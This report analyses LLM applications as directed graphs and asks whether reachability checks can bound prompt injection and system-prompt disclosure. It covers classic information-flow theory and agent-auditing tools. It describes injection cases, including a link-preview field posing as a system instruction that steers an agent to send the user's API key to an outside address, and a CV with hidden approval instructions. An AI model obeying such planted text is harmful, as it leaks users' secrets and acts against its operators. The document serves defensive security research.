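# Graph models of trust and information flow in LLM applications, and whether reachability checks can bound instruction leakage

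## The parts of an LLM application and the two ways instructions leak

An LLM application is a program in which a large language model (LLM) does part of the work, such as a support chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent that sorts and answers email. The model only turns text into more text, while ordinary code gathers its input and acts on its output. Engineers can draw such a program as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component can influence another. Security questions then become questions about paths through the graph, such as whether text on a stranger's web page can affect which emails the program sends, or whether the operator's instructions to the model can reach a customer. A simple search algorithm answers such questions almost instantly. Judging how useful the answers are is harder, because nearly every path runs through a language model, and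 nobody can predict what a language model will pass along.

### What goes into a model call

A model call is one request to a language model. The input, called the context, is all the text the application sends, and the output is the text the model generates. The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the application has to send everything the model needs each time.

In an online shop's website assistant, for example, the context begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The operator tells the model to be polite and allow refunds within 30 days, and includes a discount code that only a few large customers should have. The customer's message comes next. A search step may add a few pages from the shop's product files, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the assistant has memory, the application also adds notes it saved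 from earlier conversations. If the model's output requests a lookup, such as checking a delivery date on a supplier's website, the code fetches the page, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls the code that joins these pieces the "context composer". It puts high-privilege text (the system prompt, the user's request) and low-privilege text (search results, web page previews) into one window, which the model processes as a single sequence. Some of that text arrives unrequested, because many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in the conversation. The preview includes the page's title and its description field, which a human visitor normally never looks at. The paper's sample attack is in a description field. It is written to look like a system instruction and tells the agent to "verify connectivity"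 by requesting a web address that contains the user's API key, a password for software services.

### No enforced boundary between commands and data

The application's code has a record of where each piece of the context came from, but almost all of that record is lost when the pieces are joined. Chat formats put markers between the system prompt and the user's turn, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight, but these measures only make the model more likely to follow the system prompt over other text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to how models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far, and that procedure doesn't distinguish commands from data.

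Older systems had the same problem and mostly solved it by separating commands from data. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) uses the example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form field and a poorly written program pastes it into its own command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine treats the text as a value and never runs it as a command.

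Language models have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well comply. David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix. He suggests comparing the problem to a confused deputy instead, where someone without authority talks a component that has it into misusing it. For example, a supplier's web page has no right to send email from the shop's account, but it could contain instructions that lead the shop's assistant, which does have that right, to send one.

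In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, the security consultant GTKlondike drew an early diagram of a generic LLM application with four elements: outside text, the model, server-side functions and private data. The diagram makes the boundary between the outside world and the model two-way. If strangers can influence the model's input, they can also influence its output, so the surrounding code should treat that output as untrusted too, even when the operator wrote the system prompt with care.

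### Drawing the application as a graph

A directed graph has a set of nodes *V* and a set of edges *E*, each an ordered pair of nodes. The edge (*x*, *y*), also written *x* → *y*, goes only from *x* to *y*. A path from *s* to *t* is a sequence of nodes that starts with *s* and ends with *t*, with an edge from each node to the next. If such a path exists, *t* is reachable from *s*.

An application graph is a directed graph of an LLM application's components, in which *x* → *y* means that *x* can influence *y*. The two most important kinds of node are sources, where secret or untrusted content enters, and sinks, where its arrival would do harm. A reachability check looks for any path from a given source to a given sink. It marks the source, then repeatedly marks every node that an edge from a marked node leads to, until no new marks appear. If the sink is marked at the end, a path exists. The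 work grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, so the check is practical even for very large applications.

Types and labels add information to the graph. A typed graph gives each node a kind, such as prompt, agent or tool, and each edge a kind, such as reading, writing or calling. An engineer can then state a rule such as "no path from a web page to a tool that sends anything". A label marks how far to trust a piece of data (its integrity) and who may see it (its confidentiality). For example, the shop's system prompt has high integrity and only the operator may see it, while a supplier's page has low integrity and anyone may see it. In a drawing these labels are only annotations, but some systems attach them to the data and enforce them at runtime.

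People who build with language models use the word "graph" for several things. Macedo (2026), in *What makes prompts a graph*, distinguishes three: the pattern of intermediate thoughts that a model generates while it solves one problem, the shape that a conversation among several agents happens to trace, and a structure that an engineer writes down and a runtime executes, as in the software framework LangGraph. An application graph is closest to the third. Macedo defines its nodes as model calls and ordinary processing steps, and its edges as data or control dependencies. A graph drawn for security analysis also needs nodes for the content, since the attack starts in the web page. It also matters for security that, as Macedo points out, a graph that exists only as the trace of a finished run cannot be checked beforehand.

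In the shop assistant, a front agent talks to the customer. When the assistant has to send an email, ordinary code extracts a command from the front agent's text, such as "send the return form to this address". The code stores the command as a separate object, called a parsed instruction, with a record of where it came from. A second agent takes the instruction, writes the message and calls the email tool.

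| Node | What it stands for | Edges out |
|---|---|---|
| P | System prompt, with the refund rules and the secret discount code | to A |
| U | The customer's messages | to A |
| K | The shop's own product knowledge | to A |
| W | A supplier's web page | to A |
| A | Front agent | to R and I |
| I | Parsed instruction | to B |
| B | Mail agent | to T |
| R | Reply channel, which the customer reads | none |
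| T | Email tool | none |

### Disclosure and injection

"Instruction leakage" has no settled meaning. This report uses it for two separate failures because both are questions about paths. Instruction disclosure happens when someone learns hidden instructions, such as a system prompt, that they should not have. Instruction injection happens when untrusted text takes effect as if it were an authorised instruction. In the shop, disclosure is the customer learning the discount code, and injection is the supplier's page causing an email that nobody at the shop wanted to send.

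Even the narrower terms are still changing. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams use. The 2025 edition of its list for LLM applications had an entry called System Prompt Leakage. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), that entry became Hidden Context Exposure in the August 2026 edition and now covers everything in the context that the user doesn't see, including tool descriptions and policy text retrieved by a search step.

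OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should not serve as a security control. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. The figure is useful to an attacker, but if knowing it is enough to get past the limit, the bank's mistake was relying on a language model to enforce the limit. Ordinary code should check the limit, and passwords and keys should never go into the prompt. The 2026 edition, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), likewise says designers should assume that attackers can discover anything in the hidden context.

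The 2025 entry also argues that attackers don't need the exact wording of a prompt, because they can work out many of its rules by using the application and watching what it does. This makes it hard to define disclosure cleanly. A customer who asks the shop about a return on day 29, and then about another on day 31, has found the refund period without seeing any of P. It would be odd to call that an attack, since the operator put the refund rules in the prompt so that they would shape the replies.

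The discount code is different because ordinary customers don't need it. Following OWASP's advice, the shop would take the code out of P and have the checkout software apply the discount to the accounts that qualify. On the graph, the code would then have its own node, with no edge to A. In the current graph, P is a single node that holds both the rules and the code, so a check that starts from P cannot distinguish them.

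Injection, which OWASP calls prompt injection, ranks first on the OWASP list, but the evidence for that ranking is mixed. The 2026 edition gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to a set of 6,639 recorded incidents. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if only the incidents had counted. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block the attack that few successes reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if most victims never noticed or if attackers had easier ways in. The incident data can't establish how common injection is, and the case for taking it seriously rests more on how models process text.

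Each failure can also lead to the other. An attacker who has extracted a prompt knows which rules an injected instruction has to get around, and in one of OWASP's scenarios the attacker extracts the prompt first and then injects instructions. Injection can also be used to disclose private text. In the attack that Lan and colleagues describe, text from a web page steers the agent into sending private text from its context out through a tool, while the reply that the user sees looks normal.

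### What a bare check finds in the shop

P can reach R by the path P → A → R, so disclosure is possible in this graph. Injection is also possible, because W can reach T by the path W → A → I → B → T.

The other pairs give the same result. Everything that enters the application passes through A, and both exits are downstream of A, so each of the four inputs (P, U, K and W) can reach both sinks (R and T). For example, P reaches T, so the discount code could leave by email without ever appearing in the chat. The check does return "no" for some other pairs, such as W to K, so the supplier's page cannot alter the shop's own product files. Even that result holds only if the graph isn't missing an edge.

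The shop cannot simply cut the paths, because it needs them for ordinary business. Without a path from P to R, the refund rules would have no effect on what customers hear. Without a path from W to T, the assistant could not email anyone the delivery date from the supplier's page. The attacks use the same edges as this ordinary business, and a bare graph shows only whether an edge exists, not how much information it carries. The edge from A to R looks the same whether it lets through a polite sentence about refunds or the whole text of P.

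So for both questions the check returns only "possible". An assistant that pastes its entire prompt into the first reply has the same graph as one that reveals only the length of the refund period after ten thousand attempts to extract its prompt.

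## What a missing path proves in ordinary programs

A missing path can prove far more than an existing one. In an ordinary program, under specified conditions, the lack of a path from a source to a sink proves that nothing done at the source can change what appears at the sink. The ideas behind that proof date from the 1970s and early 1980s, when the usual concern was military computers that held both secret and unclassified files. Graph defences for LLM applications take much of their vocabulary from this work.

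### Security classes and the order between them

Access control restricts who may open a file but doesn't track where the contents go afterwards, so a colleague's program that may open a secret file can pass its text to someone who may not. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) addresses this by giving every file, variable and user a security class and specifying which classes may flow into which. Here, *A* ≤ *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*. (Denning uses an arrow, which would be easy to confuse with a graph edge.) Anything a program computes from information in both *A* and *B* has class *A* ⊕ *B*.

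Denning then argues that these rules can't be arbitrary. If *A* ≤ *B* and *B* ≤ *C*, then *A* ≤ *C* must hold, because otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what the rules forbid in one. A program allowed to compute *c* = *a* + *b* can copy *a* into *c* by setting *b* to zero. So *A* ⊕ *B* must be at least as restrictive as both *A* and *B*, and it should be no more restrictive than that requires. If there are finitely many classes, including a lowest one for public constants, they form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

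In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of these categories. Medical information may flow into a file marked {medical, financial} but not into one marked {financial}. A table that combines medical and financial records belongs in {medical, financial}.

The lattice lets us check each edge separately, because if every edge goes from a class to one that may receive its information, so does every path. Suppose the shop has only two classes, public and operator-only. The system prompt P is operator-only, and the front agent A computes its text partly from P, so everything A writes is operator-only. The reply channel R is public, so the edge from A to R breaks the rule whatever the reply contains.

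Biba worked out the counterpart for integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The strict version of the policy reverses the order, so information may flow only from more trusted places to less trusted ones. Anything a program computes from several inputs is then only as trustworthy as the least trusted of them. A parsed instruction that A produced with the supplier's page W in its context therefore has the page's low integrity.

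Integrity does not exactly mirror confidentiality. A program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* point out that it can introduce bad data without reading any. A language model does this when it makes up a delivery date, and no search for paths from W will find the invented date.

### Noninterference

Denning's account of a flow is that information in one place "affects" information in another. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave that word an exact meaning. They treat the system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and changes state whenever a user issues a command. A history *w* is a sequence of pairs, each made up of a user and a command. Write out(*w*, *u*) for what user *u* sees after history *w*, and purge_G(*w*) for the same history with every command by members of group *G* deleted. Then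 *G* does not interfere with another group *G*′ if

out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge_G(*w*), *u*) for every history *w* and every user *u* in *G*′.

In words: delete everything that *G* ever did, replay the rest, and nobody in *G*′ sees any difference.

This property is strong mainly because the equation holds for every history. An attacker who knows the whole design and revises each input after seeing the last result still produces some history *w*, which the equation covers. So a system with this property doesn't need testing against increasingly clever inputs, which is why a proof of it would be so attractive for an LLM application.

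The shop doesn't have the property, and it shouldn't. If we treat the supplier as a user whose commands are edits to the web page, deleting those commands changes the delivery dates the shop emails to its customers.

### A leak without a copy

There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can check the definition by replaying them all. Program analysis replaces the histories with a finite graph. A program dependence graph has a node for each statement and each test, and two main kinds of edge. A data edge runs from *x* to *y* if *x* assigns a variable that *y* reads, and the program can get from *x* to *y* without reassigning that variable on the way. A control edge runs from a test to a statement if the test's result decides whether the statement runs.

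The control edges are necessary because of programs like this one:

```
1  secret = read_bit()
2  shown = 0
3  if secret == 1: shown = 1
4  print(shown)
```

No line copies `secret` into `shown`, yet the program always prints the secret bit. When the bit is 0, the assignment in line 3 doesn't run, and the reader learns the bit from that. Denning calls this an implicit flow, in contrast to an explicit flow, where a statement moves the data directly.

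Line 3 needs two nodes, 3a for the test and 3b for the assignment. The graph has five nodes and four edges: a data edge from 1 to 3a, a control edge from 3a to 3b, and data edges from 3b to 4 and from 2 to 4. The search for what can influence the printed value starts at line 4 and follows the edges backwards.

| Step | Node examined | Edges leading into it | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | data from 2, data from 3b | 2, 3b |
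| 2 | 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 3b | control from 3a | 3a |
| 4 | 3a | data from 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | none | none |

The search marked line 1, so a path exists from the secret to the output. It examined each node and edge once, which took |*V*| + |*E*| = 9 small steps. The marked nodes are called the backward slice of line 4.

Without the control edge, the search would have stopped after step 3 with only lines 2, 3b and 4 marked and reported no path. Taint tracking, a common technique that marks suspicious data and follows its copies, also misses such paths if it follows only data edges.

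When a program has procedures, a path search has to match each return to its call. Wasserrab and Lohner's *Proving Information Flow Noninterference by Reusing a Machine-Checked Correctness Proof for Slicing* gives the example of a program that calls the same `swap` procedure on two secret variables in one place and on two public ones in another. A plain search enters `swap` from the public call and leaves it through the secret one, so it finds a path that no run of the program can follow. An older algorithm by Horwitz, Reps and Binkley avoids this by adding shortcut edges across each call and then searching in two phases, so that a path that enters a procedure from one call can't leave through another. The same problem arises with the shop's front agent, A. If A handles two customers in separate model calls and keeps no memory, a graph with a single node for A has a spurious path from one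 customer's message to the other's reply.

### Why no path means no influence

The theorem that connects the graph to noninterference applies to two runs of the same program that start with the same values in all public variables but may differ in their secret variables. If no dependence path leads from the secret inputs to the public outputs, and both runs finish, they end with the same public values.

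Wasserrab, Lohner and Snelting (2009) proved this for code within a single procedure, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Their framework works with abstract graphs, so the result applies to any language that meets a list of conditions. They applied it to a simple teaching language and to Java bytecode. Wasserrab and Lohner's version adds procedure calls. Most of the work went into their slicing framework, which takes 19,200 lines, while proving noninterference from it takes only another 1,400.

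That step is short enough to sketch. Add a node High at the start of the program that sets all the secret variables, and a node Low at the end that reads all the public ones. Search backwards from Low. Now replace every statement outside the slice with one that does nothing. The public variables still end with the same values, because a statement that could have changed them would have had a path to Low and the search would have marked it. (This is the correctness theorem for slicing, and it is where most of the 19,200 lines go.)

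If High is not in the slice, the trimmed program never uses a secret starting value. Two runs of the trimmed program that start with the same public values therefore start with the same values for everything it reads, so they take the same branches and compute the same values at every step. Each original run ends with the same public values as its trimmed version, so the two original runs also end with the same public values.

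The theorem compares two runs only if both finish. A program that loops forever if the secret bit is 1 and otherwise prints "done" satisfies the theorem, since no two finished runs differ, but anyone watching the screen learns the bit. The proof also assumes a deterministic program with all its input fixed at the start. A language model that samples its words at random meets this assumption only if the random numbers count as part of the input.

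### Policies written as graph queries

Noninterference is too strict for most useful software. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right, and that depends on the password. In *Exploring and Enforcing Application Security Guarantees via Program Dependence Graphs*, Johnson, Waye and colleagues (2014) describe PIDGIN, a tool for stating rules weaker than noninterference. It builds the dependence graph of a Java program and lets a developer write security policies as queries on the graph, with a policy holding if its query returns nothing.

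Their introductory example is a guessing game. The program picks a secret number from 1 to 10, asks the player for a guess, and prints whether the guess was right. One policy is that the program must not cheat by choosing its number after seeing the guess. The query intersects the set of everything the player's input can reach with the set of everything that can reach the secret number. The intersection is empty, so the policy holds.

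Asking for noninterference between the secret number and the screen fails, as it should, with two paths. Both go through the comparison `secret == guess`. The developer can therefore state a policy that does hold, namely that every path from the secret to the screen passes through this comparison. To check it, PIDGIN deletes the comparison node and searches again:

`pgm.removeNodes(check).between(secret, outputs) is empty`

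If no path is left, every path went through the comparison. Goguen and Meseguer had already written a rule of this form in their own notation, allowing two groups to communicate only through a given set of commands.

A related query tests whether a flow happens only under certain conditions. Suppose a program prints a secret only after checking that the password is correct and that the user is the administrator. The checks may not be on the secret's path, since the secret goes straight from storage to the screen, but the print statement depends on both checks through control edges. PIDGIN deletes every node that runs only when both checks succeed, then looks for any remaining path.

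Johnson and colleagues tried the tool on six Java programs, the largest of which had about 22,000 lines of its own code and over 450,000 including libraries. They timed fourteen policies. The slowest took about 27 seconds to check, and the others each took under seven. The later conference paper, *Exploring and Enforcing Security Guarantees via Program Dependence Graphs*, reports that building the graph of a program with 330,000 lines took 90 seconds. So speed was not an obstacle, even for graphs far larger than any drawing of the shop.

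On a public suite of small vulnerable programs, PIDGIN found 159 of 163 vulnerabilities, while FlowDroid, a taint tracker, found 117. That is a good result for a practical tool, but the theorem rules out misses only when the graph is complete. PIDGIN's graph can be incomplete because the tool doesn't handle reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose at runtime which code to call, and because it makes convenient assumptions about library functions whose source it doesn't have.

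### What a path doesn't prove

The theorem runs in one direction only. This two-line program has a dependence path from the secret `h` to the public variable `l`:

```
l = h
l = l - h
```

Wasserrab and Lohner note that slicing rejects some programs that leak nothing, such as one that always ends with `l` equal to 0 and one that copies `h` into `l` only inside `if false`. They mention a theorem prover that accepts such programs because it checks values as well as dependences, but its published examples are very small.

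A sound analysis never reports "no flow" where a flow exists, but it may raise false alarms like these. No algorithm can decide for every program whether a given branch ever runs, so an analysis that always finishes has to risk either missing real flows or reporting false ones, and for security it should risk the false ones. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that methods which chain together all the potential flows leave the analyst with many cases that can't actually occur.

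Wasserrab and Lohner present slicing as more precise than most type systems, in which the compiler checks a security class for each variable. But Mantel and Sudbrock (2012) found that the 2009 graph analysis and a type system by Hunt and Sands had exactly the same precision on a simple language. Graph analysis gains precision by tracking the order of statements and keeping procedure calls separate, and a good type system can do some of that too.

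Like a path in the shop's graph, a dependence path does not show how much information flows along it. In the guessing game, a wrong guess rules out only one number in ten, but the search would also return "path exists" if the program printed the secret number. Distinguishing these two cases requires a different kind of analysis that measures leakage in bits.

### Deliberate exceptions

Useful programs break noninterference on purpose, so a policy has to specify where they may do so. Such a deliberate release of secret data is called declassification. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a program prints the last four digits of a credit card number. The policy requires every path from the card number to the output to go through the return value of the function that extracts those digits.

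Endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted, is the same kind of exception for integrity. A web application has to build database queries from text that strangers type, so there will always be a path from that text to the database. The developer can require every such path to pass through a function that neutralises any database commands in the text. Johnson and colleagues also describe this policy, but they don't call it endorsement.

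Neither policy establishes that the function works correctly. If the function that should return four digits returned all sixteen, the query would still produce no results. But the query does reduce what must be reviewed from the whole program to one function, which a person can read or a prover can verify. Goguen and Meseguer thought the older practice of declaring whole subsystems "trusted" and exempting them from the rules was unnecessarily dangerous, and preferred to state exactly what each subsystem may do.

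In the shop example, a policy's usefulness depends heavily on which node gets the exception. Every path from the system prompt to the customer passes through A, so a policy that names A as the declassifier holds. But that policy is nearly useless, because A is a language model and nobody can review it the way they would review a function that returns four digits. A policy for email can be more useful, because every path from the supplier's page to the email tool passes through the parsed instruction I, which ordinary code creates. That code could accept only a few approved templates and only the customer's own address, and a reviewer could read it in an afternoon.

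### Four premises

A claim that "no path" means "no influence" holds for a real system only if the following four things are true of it.

1. Every real flow has an edge. PIDGIN assumes that a library function without source code depends only on its arguments and changes nothing else in memory, and a function that does more creates a flow with no edge. Denning gives the example of a language that doesn't check array bounds, so that a program can read or write memory that its text never mentions.

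2. The labels are correct. In Denning's compile-time check the programmer declares the class of each variable, and a wrong declaration goes straight into the result. Labels that a machine updates at runtime can be wrong as well. Denning describes a short program, due to Fenton, that uses two if-statements to transfer a secret bit into a variable still labelled public. The machine raises a label only when an assignment runs, and the program leaks through the assignments that don't.

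3. The graph does not change unnoticed. A proof about last month's program doesn't cover today's. Johnson and colleagues suggest running the policies with every nightly build, and PIDGIN reports an error if a policy names a function that no longer exists. Systems whose components can pass access rights to one another while they run are much harder, and in general the question of whether a right will spread may be undecidable.

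4. The attacker observes only the modelled sinks. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the function out contains all the information the system gives its users, and they set aside anything users learn by other means. Denning leaves out covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is. Even the security mechanism can become an unmodelled sink. If a system blocks forbidden operations and logs each attempt, a program that has read a secret number *x* can attempt exactly *x* forbidden operations, and its owner can read *x* off the log.

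## Typed graphs of LLM applications and the path searches run on them

Security researchers have built graph tools for auditing LLM applications that list the paths that exist, as leads for someone to follow up, whereas a proof about an ordinary program starts from a missing path. The list is useful only if it is short, and it will be long in an application where everything passes through one language model. Types shorten it, because a rule can then specify particular kinds of node in a particular order. The auditing tools differ mainly in whether a node represents a whole tool, a single operation in the source code, or one step of one run.

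### Three labels on tools

The simplest of these graphs has only tools as nodes. It suits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. A program that offers tools through the protocol is called an MCP server. A user might install one server for reading web pages and another for sending email, and their suppliers may not know about each other.

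The best-known warning about such mixtures is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data and send it off. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether. He adds that one server can supply all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and could publish text by opening a pull request.

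Six weeks later Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, released a scanner that searches for this combination using a method it called toxic flow analysis. The graph's nodes are the agent's tools, and an edge from one tool to another means that the agent could use the second after the first. Each tool has properties, such as how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. To build the graph, the scanner reads the configuration of the agents on a user's machine and lists their MCP servers and tools. It can also use records from agents in production. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a second step, in which the scanner finds and scores the tool sequences that would violate security if the agent ran them.

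Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two such flows:

- A data leak flow needs a tool that returns untrusted content, a tool that reads private data, and a "public sink" tool that can pass information to an attacker.
- A destructive flow needs a tool that returns untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, for example by deleting files or sending money.

One tool may play several of these parts at once, as GitHub's server did.

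Invariant Labs argues that a proper audit has to consider every possible combination of an agent's tools. Twenty tools have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The labels greatly reduce the work. If four of the 20 tools return untrusted content, five read private data and three can send data out, there are at most 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 data leak flows to report. If the agent may call any tool after any other, every tool has an edge to every other tool, so little path search is needed, and a data leak flow exists exactly when each of the three labels appears somewhere in the toolset.

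That makes the result depend entirely on the labels, and the shop assistant is hard to label. Its page-fetching tool returns untrusted content, and its email tool is a public sink, but the discount code is in the system prompt, which no tool reads. If the shop's product files count as public, the data leak rule as written matches no private data tool and produces no finding, even though there is a path from the prompt to the email tool. Whether the assistant has a destructive flow depends on whether someone considers an unwanted email destructive enough for that label.

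The announcements describe example cases but give no detection rate for toxic flow analysis. In one case, Snyk Labs describes an agent that read tickets from the project tracker Jira, had access to local files that might contain passwords, and could make web requests. Many other toolsets would produce the same flow, such as one that reads public pull requests instead of tickets or a database instead of files. The coarse graph is most useful here, since a user can learn in seconds that a newly installed tool adds the last capability such a flow needs. Snyk now calls the scanner Agent Scan and has extended it to agent skills, which are packaged instructions and code that an agent can load.

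### Inside a tool server

Toxic flow analysis labels tools without examining their code, but whether a tool deserves a label depends on that code. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes MCP-BiFlow, which analyses the code without running it and follows data in two directions. On the request side, it looks for paths from the arguments in a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as a shell command or a database query. On the return side, it looks for paths from outside content that the tool has fetched to the value the tool returns. General-purpose analysers don't usually treat a return value as a sink, but MCP-BiFlow does because a model will read it.

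Much of the work is finding where each tool begins. MCP servers register and dispatch tools in many styles, and an analyser misses any tool whose style it doesn't recognise. When Hou and colleagues switched off the part of MCP-BiFlow that recognises these styles, the confirmed findings in their review set fell from 424 to 287. A search on the reduced graph would not have revealed that about a third of the findings were missing.

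MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 publicly known vulnerabilities, while the best of four rival tools found 11. Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 repositories of MCP servers. It produced 549 groups of candidate paths, of which manual review confirmed 118 as vulnerabilities, in 87 servers. One of these servers was a text editor that put a folder's path into a shell command after checking only that the path was absolute, though an absolute path can still contain shell commands. The first round of review eliminated 216 groups. The most common reason, which applied to 122 of them, was that the user's input did not really control where the request went. In another 53, the target was effectively fixed or only the configuration could change it. Hou and colleagues warn against reading 118 out of 549 as the tool's precision, because their final review used deliberately strict standards for what to report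 to developers.

### A graph around each sensitive operation

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) starts from the dangerous end of the path. Its opening example has three agent tools that each run a system command. The first puts text supplied by the agent straight into the command. The second overwrites that text with a constant before the command runs. The third passes the text on but restricts it with an allowlist. A scanner that only looks for command execution reports all three alike.

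Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, builds a separate small graph around each sensitive operation in an agent's source code. Such operations include running commands, writing files, querying databases and controlling a browser. The graph has nodes for the operation, the function or agent tool that contains it, the source of its input, any trust boundary the input crosses, any visible guard, and the effect on the outside world. It has five kinds of edge:

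| Edge | What it records |
|---|---|
| `contains` | This function contains the operation |
| `may_data_depend_on` | A source may influence a value that the operation uses |
| `may_cross` | The value may come from a less trusted context |
| `may_guard` | A nearby check may restrict the operation |
| `may_cause` | The operation may have this kind of external effect |

AgentSecGraph searches for paths as it builds the graph. It traces the values that the operation uses backwards through local assignments until it reaches a recognised source, such as a parameter that the agent fills in. For Python, it works on the parsed structure of the code, so it can end the path where a constant replaces the agent's text. For JavaScript and TypeScript, its tracing is weaker and closer to text matching. Adapters for common agent frameworks identify the functions that the developer has exposed to the model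 as tools, since their parameters would otherwise look like any others.

Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 repositories of agent software with 37,542 source files. It finished in 50.8 minutes on an ordinary laptop and found 23,866 candidate operations. It recovered a dependency from some source to the operation for 9,821 of them (41.15%) and found a possible guard for 3,075 (12.88%).

None of those 9,821 dependencies proves that an attacker can reach the operation. A `may_data_depend_on` edge from a parameter to a command shows that the function would pass a value to the command if something called the function with that value. Whether an attacker can choose the value also depends on who calls the function, how the operator has deployed the agent, and what the model will write into the parameter. AgentSecGraph analyzes only local code, so it lacks this information. The other edges are weaker evidence.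 A `may_guard` edge means that a check is visible, but the check could be useless. AgentSecGraph assigns every `may_cause` edge from the operation's category, so a file-writing call gets a file-system effect even though no one has observed it writing a file. The totals for sources, dependencies and trust-boundary crossings are identical across the corpus, so Cui counts them as a single piece of evidence.

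A missing edge also doesn't prove that there is no dependency, because AgentSecGraph's analysis isn't sound. It doesn't track a value through the whole program, and it can miss tools that a program registers while running. The 14,045 candidates without a recovered dependency may therefore still have one. The analyser found a dependency for 84.14% of file-writing operations but only 1.87% of browser-control operations. Cui cautions that such gaps reflect the analyser and the corpus and must not be read as differences in how common vulnerabilities are.

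To check the candidates, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 behaviours were real, but guards or conditions of use kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many candidates are vulnerabilities, but they show that a path can work without being one.

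Cui also compared the full graph with two reduced versions on nine cases. The full graph kept 91.1% of the relevant security context, against 40.0% for a version with only structure and effects and 20.0% for the bare operation. The comparison's design nearly guarantees this result, because the reduced versions cannot record guards.

### Testing the paths by running the agent

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLens, a tool for auditing an agent before release that also tries out the paths it finds. Its first graph is fairly conventional and comes from static analysis of the agent's source code and configuration. Each node represents a component and records its name, its type (such as a language model interface or a tool wrapper) and details such as its location in the code. The edges represent calls, data flow and control flow.

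AgentLens then annotates the nodes with potential weaknesses and guardrails. It finds some potential weaknesses by searching public vulnerability databases for reports about similar components, though Lv and colleagues excluded existing reports about the versions they were testing. It finds others by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scan the source with ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications. For each guardrail, such as input validation, a permission check or a request for human approval, AgentLens also records the rule it enforces.

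The query is a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before backing up to try the next. It starts at nodes where outside text can enter, such as a prompt, an uploaded file or a retrieval query, and looks for routes to critical operations such as running code or reading files. Agents work in loops, so the first list of paths is full of near-duplicates. AgentLens drops any path that lies wholly inside another. It then groups the paths that have the same start, the same end and the same weaknesses, and keeps one from each group. The remaining paths get a score:

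priority(*p*) = 0.7 × *V*(*p*)/*V*max − 0.3 × *L*(*p*)/*L*max

*V*(*p*) is the total severity of the weaknesses on path *p*, *L*(*p*) is the path's length, and *V*max and *L*max are the largest values on the list. The path with the highest total severity scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it is also the longest. A path with half that severity and a quarter of that length scores 0.35 − 0.075 = 0.275, so it ranks lower. Length lowers the score because each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail. In their experiments, Lv and colleagues tested every path that survived the filtering, so the score did not affect which ones they tested.

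For each path, a language model writes test inputs that suit the components and guardrails along the way, and it spreads them over as many as five turns of an otherwise ordinary task. AgentLens runs the agent in a test environment with its usual defences switched on and checks whether a security violation actually happens. Human experts then review the findings. The results for five popular coding agents were as follows:

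| Agent | Weakness notes | Paths tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 | 62.86% |

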